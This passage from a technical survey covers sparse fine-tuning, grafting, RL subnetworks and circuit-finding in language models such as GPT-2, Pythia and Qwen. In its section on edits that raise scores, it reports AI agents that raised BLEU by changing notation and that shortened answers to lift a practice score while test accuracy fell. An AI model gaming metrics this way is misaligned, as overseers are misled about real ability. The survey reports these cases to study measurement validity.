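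where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Weights in the mask take their fine-tuned values and the rest keep their original ones, with no further training.

There are too many possible masks to try them all, so the team let each entry of the mask take any value between 0 and 1, which allowed gradient descent to adjust it. They started from the few weights that fine-tuning had changed most, then took 100 gradient steps to lower the grafted model's loss on the task. The final masks covered at most 0.01% of the model, or fewer than 8,500 weights.

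The model was RoBERTa-base, which has about 100 million weights, and the 13 tasks were mostly simple classifications. With the larger of two training sets, the grafts kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy on every task. On QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question, the graft scored 84.7% and the fully fine-tuned model scored 88.0%. Guessing would score 50%, so the graft kept about 91% of the improvement over guessing.

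Masks of the same size did much worse when they selected weights at random or selected the weights that had changed most. But these controls copy values that fine-tuning had fitted to work together with all the other changes. A random mask might succeed if its values were trained for it, as with the random heads in Alpaca.

Two further experiments support that suspicion. Panigrahi and colleagues retrained the weights in the mask from their original values and, separately, trained only the model's bias weights. Copying the fine-tuned biases had transferred little of the skill, yet training the biases alone worked about as well as full fine-tuning. The table shows accuracy on QNLI and on two related tests, MNLI and SNLI, that the models were not trained on.

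| Method, trained on QNLI | QNLI | MNLI | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graft | 84.7% | 71.8% | 80.1% |
| Same weights, retrained | 87.4% | 67.0% | 66.4% |
| Biases only | 87.8% | 60.5% | 57.4% |

The three versions score within about 3 points of each other on QNLI but differ by up to 23 points on SNLI. The first two change exactly the same weights, so we could not determine what the model had learned even from a complete list of the edited positions.

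The team also fine-tuned one model on eight tasks at once and found a mask for each. They measured overlap as the share of one task's mask that also appears in another's. It was small, though slightly larger for similar tasks. To test transfer, they grafted one task's mask and calculated the relative gain on each task,

(accuracy with the graft − original accuracy) / (fine-tuned accuracy − original accuracy).

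A graft mainly helped its own task and a few closely related ones. Sometimes the benefit went only one way. For example, MRPC and QQP are both paraphrase tests, and MRPC's mask helped with QQP but not vice versa. Combining the masks of several tasks kept about 70% of the gains on those tasks and related ones, but helped little with others.

These transfer results are good evidence that the copied changes are specific to a task. The low overlap is harder to interpret, because any two very small masks are likely to share few weights. To learn from it, we would need to know how much two separately found masks for the *same* task overlap.

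Whether a skill fits into a small graft also depends on the training algorithm. The results above came from training with plain gradient descent. When the team fine-tuned on a single task with AdamW, a more common optimiser, they found a small graft that worked well only when they added a penalty for changing the weights.

### Training weights chosen at random

In *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning*, Xu and Zhang (2024) randomly chose weights from two of the attention matrices in each layer instead of searching for a mask. They then fine-tuned only those weights. The table gives average scores on 11 language tasks for three sizes of OPT, an older family of open models.

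| Model | All weights trained | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125M | 62.4 | 62.1 | 60.6 | 57.0 |
| OPT-1.3B | 70.2 | 70.9 | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| OPT-13B | 75.8 | 75.8 | 76.1 | 75.2 |

In the largest model, 0.001% of the weights is about 130,000, close to the number of random positions that were enough for Syed to stop most of Qwen's loops.

Earlier studies had treated random masks as a weak baseline. Xu and Zhang attribute the masks' success to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The sparsest masks needed rates as high as 0.1, and other fine-tuning methods quickly broke down at such rates. When only a few weights can change, the loss changes more gradually and each weight must move further to reach a solution. A researcher who kept the usual learning rate would have concluded that the random weights could not learn the task.

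When Xu and Zhang trained whole columns of a matrix instead of scattered entries, scores were lower and fell faster as they trained fewer weights.

### Which weights reinforcement learning changes

The methods so far train the model on examples with known answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Developers use it widely to train reasoning, often with a program that checks the final answer.

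*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning. Only about 5% to 30% of the weights had changed by more than 0.00001, whereas supervised fine-tuning changed most of them. The changes from reinforcement learning were spread fairly evenly over the layers.

They then returned to the original model and repeated the training with every other weight frozen, using DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and PRIME, which also rewards intermediate steps. With DPO, average accuracy was 41.9% after training only the subnetwork and 40.3% after full training. With PRIME, the scores on MATH-500 were 72.2% and 69.8%. The retrained models' weights matched those of the fully trained models in 94.0% of cases for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. Part of this agreement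 is automatic, because most of the weights had barely moved in either run.

Changing the subnetwork is therefore enough to add the skill, at least with the data and settings that produced it. The experiment had no control in which a different subnetwork of the same size was trained, so it cannot show that only these weights would work.

Mukherjee and colleagues found that separate runs tend to change the same weights. Two runs with different random seeds shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with 37% expected by chance. Later work suggests that this overlap comes from numerical precision and the layout of the original weights, so it may not mean that the skill belongs in those weights.

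Models usually store weights in bfloat16, a format that keeps only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) explains that a change to a weight *w* is lost in rounding if it is smaller than roughly |*w*|/256. For a weight of 0.02, that is about 0.00008. A typical training step moves a weight by about 0.000003, so it takes about 26 steps in the same direction to change the stored value. At each step, about 99% of the weights receive a nonzero gradient, but about 99% of the stored values stay the same after rounding.

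Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, raised the learning rate so that more of the changes would survive rounding, and the sparsity largely disappeared. They also found that runs with different data and algorithms changed overlapping sets of weights, so the pattern seems to come from the starting model. When they rotated the original weights without changing the network's function, the overlap disappeared. If the locations of the changes reflected only what the network computes, the overlap should have remained.

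Training can change the same weights in two models without changing them in the same way. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that updates from reinforcement learning did not converge on shared directions across models, unlike updates from supervised fine-tuning.

### Twenty random subsets of one model

Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) ran the missing control in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*. For models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, they drew 20 random masks, each covering 1% of the weights, and ran reinforcement learning with each one separately. The tasks were mathematics problems and sorting names into alphabetical order. Training with nearly any of the masks matched or beat full training.

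The masks overlap slightly, since two random 1% masks share about 1% of their weights, which is 150,000 weights in the larger model. These shared weights probably do not explain the result, because performance fell sharply when only that many weights (0.01% of the model) could change. Weights common to every mask could not explain all 20 successes either, because even five given masks are expected to have less than one weight in common.

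Adewuyi and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning takes such small steps that only a few directions of change, *r*, affect the model's outputs. Training *k* weights then amounts to solving *r* equations with *k* unknowns, which is generally possible when *k* is larger than *r*. For one task in the smaller model, they estimate *r* at about 44, but performance collapsed at around 49,000 trainable weights, over a thousand times that number. The argument is therefore a better explanation of why many masks work than of how many weights they need.

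They conclude that how many weights are trained matters more than which ones. That seems right for scattered random weights but not for every subset. In their own experiments, training only the first or last layer did worse. Zhu and colleagues found that restricting training to the "principal" weights, those that contribute most to a matrix's strongest directions, markedly reduced performance. Random subsets may succeed partly because they always include some weights of every kind. Training only a random subset also collapsed more often. Nobody has tested random subsets in this setting on models above 1.5 billion weights.

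### Thirteen numbers that change a whole network

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) made the smallest update, in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They used reinforcement learning to train only 13 parameters in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which raised its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from 76% to 91%. Training 120 parameters raised it to 95%. Supervised training on worked answers reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120.

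It would be easy to misread this as a change to 13 weights. Their method changes each matrix *W* to

*W* + *U*Σ(*v₁P₁* + *v₂P₂* + … )*V*ᵀ.

*U*, Σ and *V* describe the two strongest directions of *W*, and each *Pᵢ* is a small random matrix that stays fixed. Training sets only the 13 numbers *vᵢ*. Many matrices share these numbers, so changing one can alter weights throughout the network. The count of 13 measures how few values training had to set, but it doesn't identify a place where the skill could be.

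Morris and colleagues compared ways of sharing the numbers and found that sharing them among matrices at a similar depth worked better than sharing them among nearby matrices of the same type. Since the *Pᵢ* were drawn at random, there is little reason to think that one particular draw was essential, although the experiments did not test this directly.

Part of the gain may be adaptation to the test format. In another evaluation in the same paper, the untrained model already scored 88.2% on GSM8K, and training 13 numbers raised this to 91.8%. The improvement was larger on the harder MATH-500 problems, from 64.6% to 74.6%. Full training reached 78.2% on those problems.

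### Changed, sufficient and needed weights

These experiments test different things about a skill, and the three-weight model shows how their results can differ. Suppose the model starts at (0, 0, 0) with threshold 1, so its output is off, and training changes w₁ and w₂ to give (1, 1, 0). Copying either changed weight into the original model is enough to turn the output on, so the finished model needs one of the two, but it doesn't matter which. Training w₃ alone would also have worked, although training left it unchanged in this case.

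Comparing models before and after training, as Mukherjee and colleagues did, shows which weights changed. Grafting shows which of those changes are enough without the rest, and training with a mask shows which weights *could* acquire the skill. To find out what the finished skill depends on, a researcher would start from the fully trained model and return a chosen set of weights to their original values:

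θ₁ − γ ⊙ (θ₁ − θ₀).

If the skill survives when those changes are removed from the trained model, the model does not need them, even if they work well as a graft. The reports of the experiments above don't include this reverse test, so they give little evidence about whether the changes are necessary.

### Comparing an edit with in-context learning

A language model can often learn a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. Earlier research found that the examples shift the residual stream at the end of the prompt in a nearly constant direction, called the task vector. Adding this vector to a run without examples reproduced much of the examples' effect.

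Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, asked four frontier models to write tasks, such as giving a word's antonym or a country's capital, into the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B. Each editor received 16 examples of a task and could not use gradients. The unedited model scored 0.3% without examples and 89.3% with 16 in the prompt. Completed edits averaged 88.5% to 93.0%, depending on the editor, and fine-tuning on the same examples gave 86.5% to 88.2%. The editors had some help from their own knowledge of the tasks, and for one editor the average fell to 80.5% when unfinished runs were included.

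In its simplest form, the edit rewrites a few MLP neurons. Each gets a key *k*, which detects the format of the prompt, and its output column holds a multiple of the task vector *v*. For an input *x* that matches the key to a positive degree, the neuron adds approximately

(*k*·*x*)²*v*.

The neuron adds the whole task vector when *k*·*x* is 1, but only a hundredth of it when *k*·*x* is 0.1, as it might be on other text.

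Skianis and Likas compared the edited models with in-context learning in several ways:

- Output agreement is the share of test questions on which the edited model, without examples, gives the same answer as the original model with examples.
- KL divergence measures how far apart the two models' probabilities for the first token of the answer are.
- Cosine similarity compares the direction in which the edit shifts the residual stream with the direction in which the examples shift it, layer by layer.

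Edited models agreed with in-context learning on 83% to 85% of questions, and fine-tuned models on 81% to 83%. Much of this agreement is expected, since two models that are each right 89% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, would both be right on about 79% of questions. Where in-context learning was wrong, edited models repeated its mistake 12% to 20% of the time and fine-tuned models 13% to 18%. The KL divergences were also similar. After the last layer, the cosine similarity was 0.67 to 0.87 for edited models and 0.72 to 0.82 for fine-tuned models.

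None of these measures distinguishes an edit that contains the task vector from ordinary fine-tuning. They mostly capture the end state of the computation, which is similar across accurate models. Reading the weights gave better evidence. In the edits that used this construction or a close variant, the added vector had a median cosine of 0.96 with the measured task vector.

Even a perfect match would cover only part of the mechanism. In-context learning has to compute the vector from the examples, a step that earlier work traced to a small number of attention heads. The edit skips this step by storing the result in an MLP. When the prompt was reworded as a question and answer, one editor's edits fell to 13%, while in-context learning kept 89% and a fine-tuned rank-one edit kept 48%. Lubana and colleagues compare models by which input changes they tolerate, and by that standard these are different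 mechanisms. Editors that were told they would be scored on four wordings did much better on them, so the key was narrow largely because of what the editors had been asked to optimise.

Skianis and Likas also tested whether the recognisable part of each edit accounted for its accuracy. In 28 of 47 edits, that part was the entire change. In nine of the other 19, it kept at least 90% of the accuracy on its own. Five edits needed both that part and the other changes. In the last five, the other changes accounted for the accuracy even though a neat key-and-value neuron was present, so someone who had only read the weights would have identified the wrong part.

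### When a better score is only a change of notation

All these comparisons depend on the score measuring the skill. Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026), in *Scalpel and Brush*, show how a sparse edit can raise a score without improving the skill. They asked an AI agent to improve Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on differential equations, using BLEU as the target. BLEU measures how many short sequences of symbols an answer shares with a reference answer, so it treats *x*^2 and *x*^{2} as different even though they are two ways to type the same formula.

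The agent changed at most 0.0084% of the weights and raised BLEU by 24% to 32% on second-order equations and by a factor of 1.8 to 2.5 on equations with polynomial right-hand sides. To check whether the solutions had improved, Koltcov and colleagues substituted each one back into its equation at five points. They accepted a solution if the two sides agreed to within a relative error of one in a million and it had the right number of free constants. The share of correct solutions had not changed. The unedited model already solved about nine in ten of these equations on the development set, and the edit made it write its solutions in the reference style.

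The edit might reveal something about how the model chooses its notation, but it does not identify a mechanism for solving differential equations. The same agent also edited the model to classify emotions in short texts. The score on that task does measure the skill, and the edit improved the classification itself several-fold.

Hennara, Hreden and colleagues (2026), in *Edits Without Abilities*, found a similar effect in a model that reads images. On English handwriting, an agent's edit cut the word error rate from 0.35 to 0.20, but the character error rate only from 0.08 to 0.07. The reference texts put a space before punctuation, and the edit made the model do the same. On visual mathematics, the agent shortened answers to fit a 256-token limit. This raised the practice score, but accuracy on a separate test fell from 24.8% to 17.1%.

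### Strengthening an old ability or building a new one

Thirteen numbers at 16 bits each take up 26 bytes, far too little to store methods for solving word problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge was already in the model and that training changed only its style, for instance by making it write longer answers. They cite Rajani and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning generally amplifies abilities the original model already has. The difference between model families in their own results fits this view. Llama models barely improved with fewer than five trained numbers, while Qwen models, whose original training may have included similar problems, improved with one.

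The failures of direct editing support the same conclusion. Hennara and colleagues' model read Arabic handwriting poorly, and none of their edits taught it to read the script. The best edit only made the model more consistent at transcribing text it could already partly read.

Yet some edits do seem to build something new. In Llama-3.2-1B, Skianis and Likas's editor wrote two arithmetic tasks into the weights, doubling a number and adding seven. Both edits scored 100%, compared with 83.4% and 80.6% for in-context learning. Their shifts to the residual stream had cosines of 0.01 and 0.00 with those of in-context learning, which shows that the edits reached the same answers by a different route. In a larger Qwen model, the editor computed the last letter of every token in the vocabulary and wrote the rule into the weights, raising accuracy on that task to 99.3%, compared with 68.5% for in-context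 learning.

Ordinary fine-tuning could strengthen an existing circuit or build a new one. To find out which, researchers would have to trace the circuit that handles a task before training and test whether the same components, in the same roles, produce the improved answers afterwards. The experiments with random masks and with 13 numbers compare the models' scores and weights, and these comparisons cannot show which happened.

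## Ablating GPT-2's circuit for naming the indirect object

Most of the experiments so far tested whether a change was enough to produce a behaviour. Removing parts of a model tests whether the behaviour needs them, which seems a natural way to find out whether a sufficient set is the mechanism. The best-known attempt used GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how it completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

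The answer is "Mary", the indirect object. The subject, "John", appears twice, so a model can solve the task by finding the names, discarding the repeated one and outputting the other. GPT-2 small gives the indirect object a higher logit than the subject in 99.3% of such sentences, and the difference averages 3.56 across all of them.

### The heads in the circuit

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, looking first for heads that change the logits directly, then for heads that influence those heads, and so on. To do this they introduced path patching, which replaces a head's output along chosen connections only, while the rest of the model still receives the original. They identified 26 heads in seven classes.

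| Class | Role |
|---|---|
| Previous token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | Attend from the second "John" to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction heads | Pass on the same position, using what the previous token heads copied |
| S-inhibition heads (four) | Carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
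| Name mover heads (three) | Attend to the remaining name and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads (two) | Attend to the same name and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover heads (eight) | Raise the right name's logit when the name movers are missing |

To check what individual heads do, they also passed names through the heads' matrices. For name movers, the name was among the five highest-scoring output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

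If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name should make it err more often. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, and the model then rated the wrong name as more likely than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4%. This is good evidence for the general algorithm, and it can't be a side effect of ablation, because the model was intact. But any model that detects repeated names would show the same result, whichever heads detect them.

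### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To knock out a head, Wang and colleagues replaced its output with an average over sentences that had the same template but three unrelated names. This keeps the grammatical information but removes information about which name is repeated.

Let *M* be the full model, *C* the circuit, and *F*(*X*) the average logit difference when every head outside *X* is knocked out. *X* \ *K* means *X* without the parts in *K*. Wang and colleagues set three criteria for a circuit:

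- Faithfulness: |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| is small, so the circuit alone performs about as well as the model.
- Completeness: |*F*(*C* \ *K*) − *F*(*M* \ *K*)| is small for every set *K* of parts of the circuit, so the two still perform alike after losing the same parts.
- Minimality: for every part *v* of the circuit, there is a set *K* of other parts such that |*F*(*C* \ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C* \ *K*)| is large, so *v* makes a difference once *K* is gone. (The paper's main text misprints this formula.)

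The three-weight model at threshold 1 shows why testing completeness involves removing the same parts from both the circuit and the model. The circuit {w₁} is faithful because it turns the output on, as the full model does. If we remove w₁ from both, the circuit is empty and its output is off, but the model still has w₂ and its output is on, which shows that the circuit is incomplete. Removing w₁ from the circuit alone would only confirm that the circuit's output depends on it, and removing it from the model alone would suggest that w₁ doesn't matter.

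An ordinary necessity test removes the whole circuit and checks whether the behaviour fails. This covers only one case of completeness, *K* = *C*.

The set {w₁, w₂} meets all three criteria. It is not minimal in the sense used so far, since either weight is sufficient alone. Wang and colleagues' minimality criterion is weaker. The weight w₁ passes it because removing w₁ makes a difference once w₂ is gone, whereas the idle weight w₃ would fail.

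The 26 heads reached 87% of the full model's logit difference, a gap of 0.46. Completeness was harder to test, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, whereas a group of twelve neurons has only 4,096. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets and whole classes of heads, and found only small gaps between circuit and model. But when they built up *K* one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit therefore fails the strictest version of the test. The sets that produced these large gaps mixed heads from several classes, and nobody could readily explain them.

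A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was *more* faithful, with a gap of only 0.1, but knocking out whole classes of heads easily showed that it was incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that omitting components that work against the answer can offset the omission of components that support it, so a circuit with both omissions may still get a good faithfulness score.

Every head passed the minimality test, but some changed the result by only about 1% of the original logit difference.

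All of these experiments left the MLPs in place. Knocking out the first layer's MLP harmed performance on the task, and so did knocking out all the later ones together. The MLPs are therefore necessary too, although the circuit doesn't include them. The first MLP processes every token, so the model probably needs it for most other tasks. Necessity alone does not show that a part has a specific role in the behaviour.

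### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over, so this ablation alone would make the heads that normally contribute most to the answer look almost irrelevant. The team labelled the eight replacement heads with the largest direct effect as backups. Before the knockout, four of these already behaved much like name movers, while the rest attended to both names equally or favoured the subject.

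The team suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours networks with backup components. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout is not required for it.

They used 1,209 factual prompts and measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with all other layers held at their normal values. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer is ablated and later layers can respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be larger because an ablation also deprives later layers of input.

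Their toy version has a component with output *x*, which normally equals the input *u*, and a later component that adds *f*:

*y* = *x* + *f*, where *f* = 0 if *x* = *u*, and *f* = *u* otherwise.

In a normal run, *y* = *u* + 0. After an ablation sets *x* to 0, *y* = 0 + *u*. The first component has a direct effect of *u* but a total effect of zero.

In the real model's middle layers, this response restored about 70% of the lost logit. Part of the response came from later attention layers. For example, when the team ablated attention in layer 18, attention in layer 20 contributed more. The rest came from late MLPs that normally lower the top answer's logit and now lowered it less. For ablations at layer 23 of 32, these MLPs accounted for almost the whole response. A small ablation effect therefore does not prove that the model has a backup component, because a component that lowers the logit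 may have weakened instead.

Backup heads also create a problem for completeness as a test of mechanism. A head that acts only after others have failed does not help produce the answer in the unedited model, so it isn't part of the mechanism as defined here. Yet a circuit without it fails the completeness test. The test helps avoid overlooking redundant parts, but it cannot distinguish active parts from backups. That requires measuring direct effects in a run of the unedited model, much as Mackie's fire experts trace the actual course of a fire.

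### Restoring and corrupting redundant parts

Redundancy also explains why the two directions of patching can give different results. Suppose components *a*, *b* and *c* don't feed into one another, and a model answers correctly when *a* and at least one of *b* and *c* have their clean values.

| Components changed | Corrupted in a clean run | Restored in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | wrong | wrong |
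| *b* | right | wrong |
| *c* | right | wrong |
| *a* and *b* | wrong | right |
| *a* and *c* | wrong | right |
| *b* and *c* | wrong | wrong |

Corrupting one component at a time identifies only *a*, and restoring one at a time identifies none of them. Finding the roles of *b* and *c* requires testing pairs.

A name mover and its backup form an OR gate, like *b* and *c*, but Heimersheim and Nanda note that the backup usually compensates only partly. If a head adds *X* to the logit difference and its backup restores 0.7*X*, ablating the head still lowers the total by 0.3*X*. They argue that a successful restoration identifies a cross-section of the circuit that is enough to carry the signal onwards from that point. In their "Nobel Peace Prize" example, restoring two connections recovers the answer, but three must stay clean to preserve it when everything else is corrupted.

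The components that patching finds also depend on the corrupted prompt. If Mary and John trade places throughout the sentence, the answer changes from Mary to John but its position stays the same, so patching finds components that track the name and misses those that track only position. Changing just the final "John" to "Mary" changes both the answer's name and its position, so patching can find both kinds. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend small changes when searching for components and a wide range of changes when confirming a circuit.

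Automated searches have the same difficulty. One kind corrupts components in turn and leaves each one corrupted if the answer survives. In the example above, it would drop whichever of *b* and *c* it tested first and keep the other. A search that restores components instead fails when two inputs are both required. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) shows that it discards the first one it tests and keeps only the second. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) runs both searches and classifies connections found only by corrupting as AND gates, and those found only by restoring as OR gates.

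This example also shows how a necessity test can fail to single out one circuit. Both {*a*, *b*} and {*a*, *c*} are sufficient, and removing either set breaks the behaviour because it removes *a*. Each set would pass as both necessary and sufficient, though *b* and *c* are interchangeable.

### Sparse circuits that share few connections

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* found more than one circuit for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. Each circuit is a subset of the model's roughly 32,500 connections between components. The search uses gradient descent to choose which connections to keep, favouring circuits that give the right name, use few connections and whose removal leaves the rest of the model unable to do the task. A penalty for reusing connections from an earlier circuit pushes each new search towards a different one.

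One pair of circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96, which is 4.1% of their combined connections and about twice the overlap expected by chance. With everything else set to zero, each circuit ranked the right name above the wrong one in every test sentence. With either circuit removed, the rest of the model did so about 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Each circuit therefore looks both sufficient and necessary.

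The 96 shared connections may correspond to *a*, so that removing either circuit disables the other. The search was also trained to make the remainder fail, so it may have included connections whose removal does damage for other reasons. The two circuits are less separate than the 4.1% suggests, because they share 64.2% of their heads and MLPs and differ mainly in how these are connected.

Twenty searches with the penalty had only 11 connections in common, and these alone gave over 90% accuracy. A further search among the 11 found a path of just three connections that reached 86.7%. It runs from the input to the first MLP, to head 10.7, and then to the output. But head 10.7 is one of Wang and colleagues' *negative* name movers, which normally lower the right name's logit. The path gives the head no information about which tokens are relevant, so it probably attends to all tokens equally.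 Since it lowers the logits of the names it attends to, it would lower the logit for "John" twice and for "Mary" once, leaving "Mary" ahead. If so, the path reaches the right answer in a way the intact model does not use.

Cutting any one of the three connections in the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but cutting any two lowered it to about 31%. One cut already breaks the path, so losing the path cannot explain the drop to 31%.

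Removing all three connections from the circuits already found lowered their average accuracy to 52.3%, and a search that had to avoid all three found no circuit above 80% accuracy. The search succeeded again when the task was split by the order of the names, which the paper takes as evidence that none of the three is indispensable. However, the split makes the task easier, because a circuit can succeed without detecting any repetition if the right answer is always the first name.

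The overlap also depends on how success is defined. With a different search method, the least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4% when circuits only had to rank the right name above the wrong one, and by 34.0% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every token. Some of the apparent alternatives therefore reproduce the model's answer but not the rest of its output.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* also gives a counting argument for expecting rivals. Suppose each of *E* connections adds at most *B* to any output, and we ignore differences smaller than δ. If we compare *D* outputs, counting every prompt, then two circuits of *s* connections must have almost the same effect whenever

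number of ways to choose *s* from *E* > (2*sB*/δ + 1)ᴰ, approximately.

A stricter version guarantees that the two circuits overlap little. The right-hand side grows very quickly with the number of prompts, so more thorough testing weakens the guarantee. The argument also shows only that the two circuits match each other, and it takes an extra assumption to conclude that they match the full model.

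### Interchangeable circuits in Pythia

Circuits with different connections may still perform the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested this on a copying task, in which the model sees five tokens followed by a target, then ten unrelated tokens, then the first five again, and must repeat the target. The study used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and drew tokens from four ranges of frequency in the training data, plus a mixed control. It searched for circuits with ACDC, which removes a connection if replacing its value with one from a corrupted prompt barely changes the output. It ran three searches for each model and token condition, keeping the settings the same within each model, for a total of 75 circuits.

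The circuits differed substantially. In the largest model, two circuits from the same frequency range overlapped by 38.5% on average, and two from different ranges by 36.6%. Testing whether each circuit was necessary did not help choose between them, because removing the circuit cut accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and to at most 0.44% in the others.

To test interchangeability, the team started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found for only one. They then compared the gain in accuracy on that condition with the average gain on the other four:

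transfer efficiency = average gain on other conditions / gain on the same condition.

A specialised set of connections would score near 0, and a fully general one would score 1. The scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.97. In models above 70 million parameters, connections found in at least three conditions were enough to recover 99% or more of what the common core lacked.

The team also replaced the residual stream at the last token with the stream from a prompt in another frequency range. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the substituted prompt at least 94% of the time. This result is weaker evidence of shared steps because the swap worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24, where the stream may already contain the final answer.

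A control experiment shows that the transfer test can detect real differences. The team trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to use a memorised table after another. In six of these transformers, ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different groups of components. The circuits for the two rules overlapped by 21%, and their transfer efficiency was −0.06. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement in the Pythia models again found different circuits with high transfer.

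The study also found that keeping every outgoing connection of the components in the common core, instead of only the selected ones, raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points. A circuit defined by whole heads, as in Wang and colleagues' work, can therefore look sufficient because of connections that nobody identified.

### Circuits from thousands of combinations of methods

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) reanalysed GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, varying seven choices of method: the search objective, the kind of ablation, the corrupted prompts, the performance measure, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts and the random seed. Every option came from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections.

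Mahale turned each circuit into a standard statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, giving the circuit's size and the layers most involved. Early layers were most involved in 47.9% of cases and late layers in 43.6%. Two statements chosen at random differed 73.2% of the time. Among circuits of the same size, they differed 27.5% of the time, compared with 42.3% for random circuits, so the searches find something real.

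As a measure of interchangeability, Mahale checked whether two circuits got the same examples right. They agreed on 60.3% of examples, but two circuits can agree often just because both are usually right. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*),

where *p* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected if the circuits' mistakes were unrelated. The result was 0.015, where 0 means no more agreement than expected and 1 means perfect agreement. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable and presents this as an answer to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*.

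### Why the two studies disagree

| | *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Model and task | Five Pythia models, mainly copying | GPT-2 small, indirect object |
| What varied | Token frequency and repeated draws | Seven choices of method |
| Circuits | 75 | 7,561 |
| Main measure | Gain on other conditions | Same examples right, corrected for chance |
| Result | 81–97% transfer | κ = 0.015 |

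Many of Mahale's circuits barely perform the task. A third have only 10 connections, and average accuracy at the low end is 51%, about chance. Two circuits performing at chance will not succeed on the same examples, but they aren't rival mechanisms, because neither is sufficient. By contrast, in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, every circuit from the models above 70 million parameters kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy.

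That objection does not apply to Mahale's most accurate circuits, which were right 95% of the time and agreed with each other on 92% of examples. Kappa was below 0.05 even at these sizes, so the circuits' few mistakes fell mostly on different examples.

The Pythia circuits might look much the same on this measure. They agreed on 78% to 93% of examples in the four larger models, where their average accuracy was 88% to 96%. Two circuits with unrelated mistakes would agree on about 79% of examples if each were 88% accurate, and on about 92% if each were 96% accurate. Agreement is therefore weak evidence that the Pythia circuits are interchangeable. The main evidence is the transfer results, which have no equivalent in Mahale. Circuits could share a computation and still make different mistakes, because each search cuts different connections around that computation.

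The ablation method also changes what a circuit must do. If everything outside the circuit is set to zero, the circuit must supply all the information the model needs to produce a name, whereas outside values taken from a similar prompt still carry much of that information. In Mahale's data, the combination of ablation method and corrupted prompts accounted for 78.8% of the variation in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale). The rules for accepting a circuit also excluded 52.3% of combinations, but unevenly, and 52% of the remaining circuits came from one of the four performance measures.

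Mahale has registered a plan to repeat the analysis on Pythia-160M, which would remove one difference between the studies. Neither study has tested whether the intact model runs several independent routes at once. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* attributes its variation to unstable searches and to the many ways of cutting a small circuit out of a redundant computation. It notes that only targeted ablation of several circuits could show separate routes.

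## Testing every subset of twelve neurons that change a riddle's answer

Wang and colleagues could only sample the combinations of heads in GPT-2's naming circuit, but a researcher can test every combination of a dozen neurons. An example from Goodfire, an interpretability company, prompted one such test.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026), from Goodfire, proposes as a working hypothesis that most neurons in modern language models have one understandable function, so researchers can study them directly. In one demonstration, Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, is given a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*. The model answers "Scar", the villain who kills the hero's father. According to *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026), removing 18 neurons that Goodfire had identified as a "Lion King" group made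 the model answer "Simba", the hero, and left "Scar" with a probability of 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left "Scar" at 0.91.

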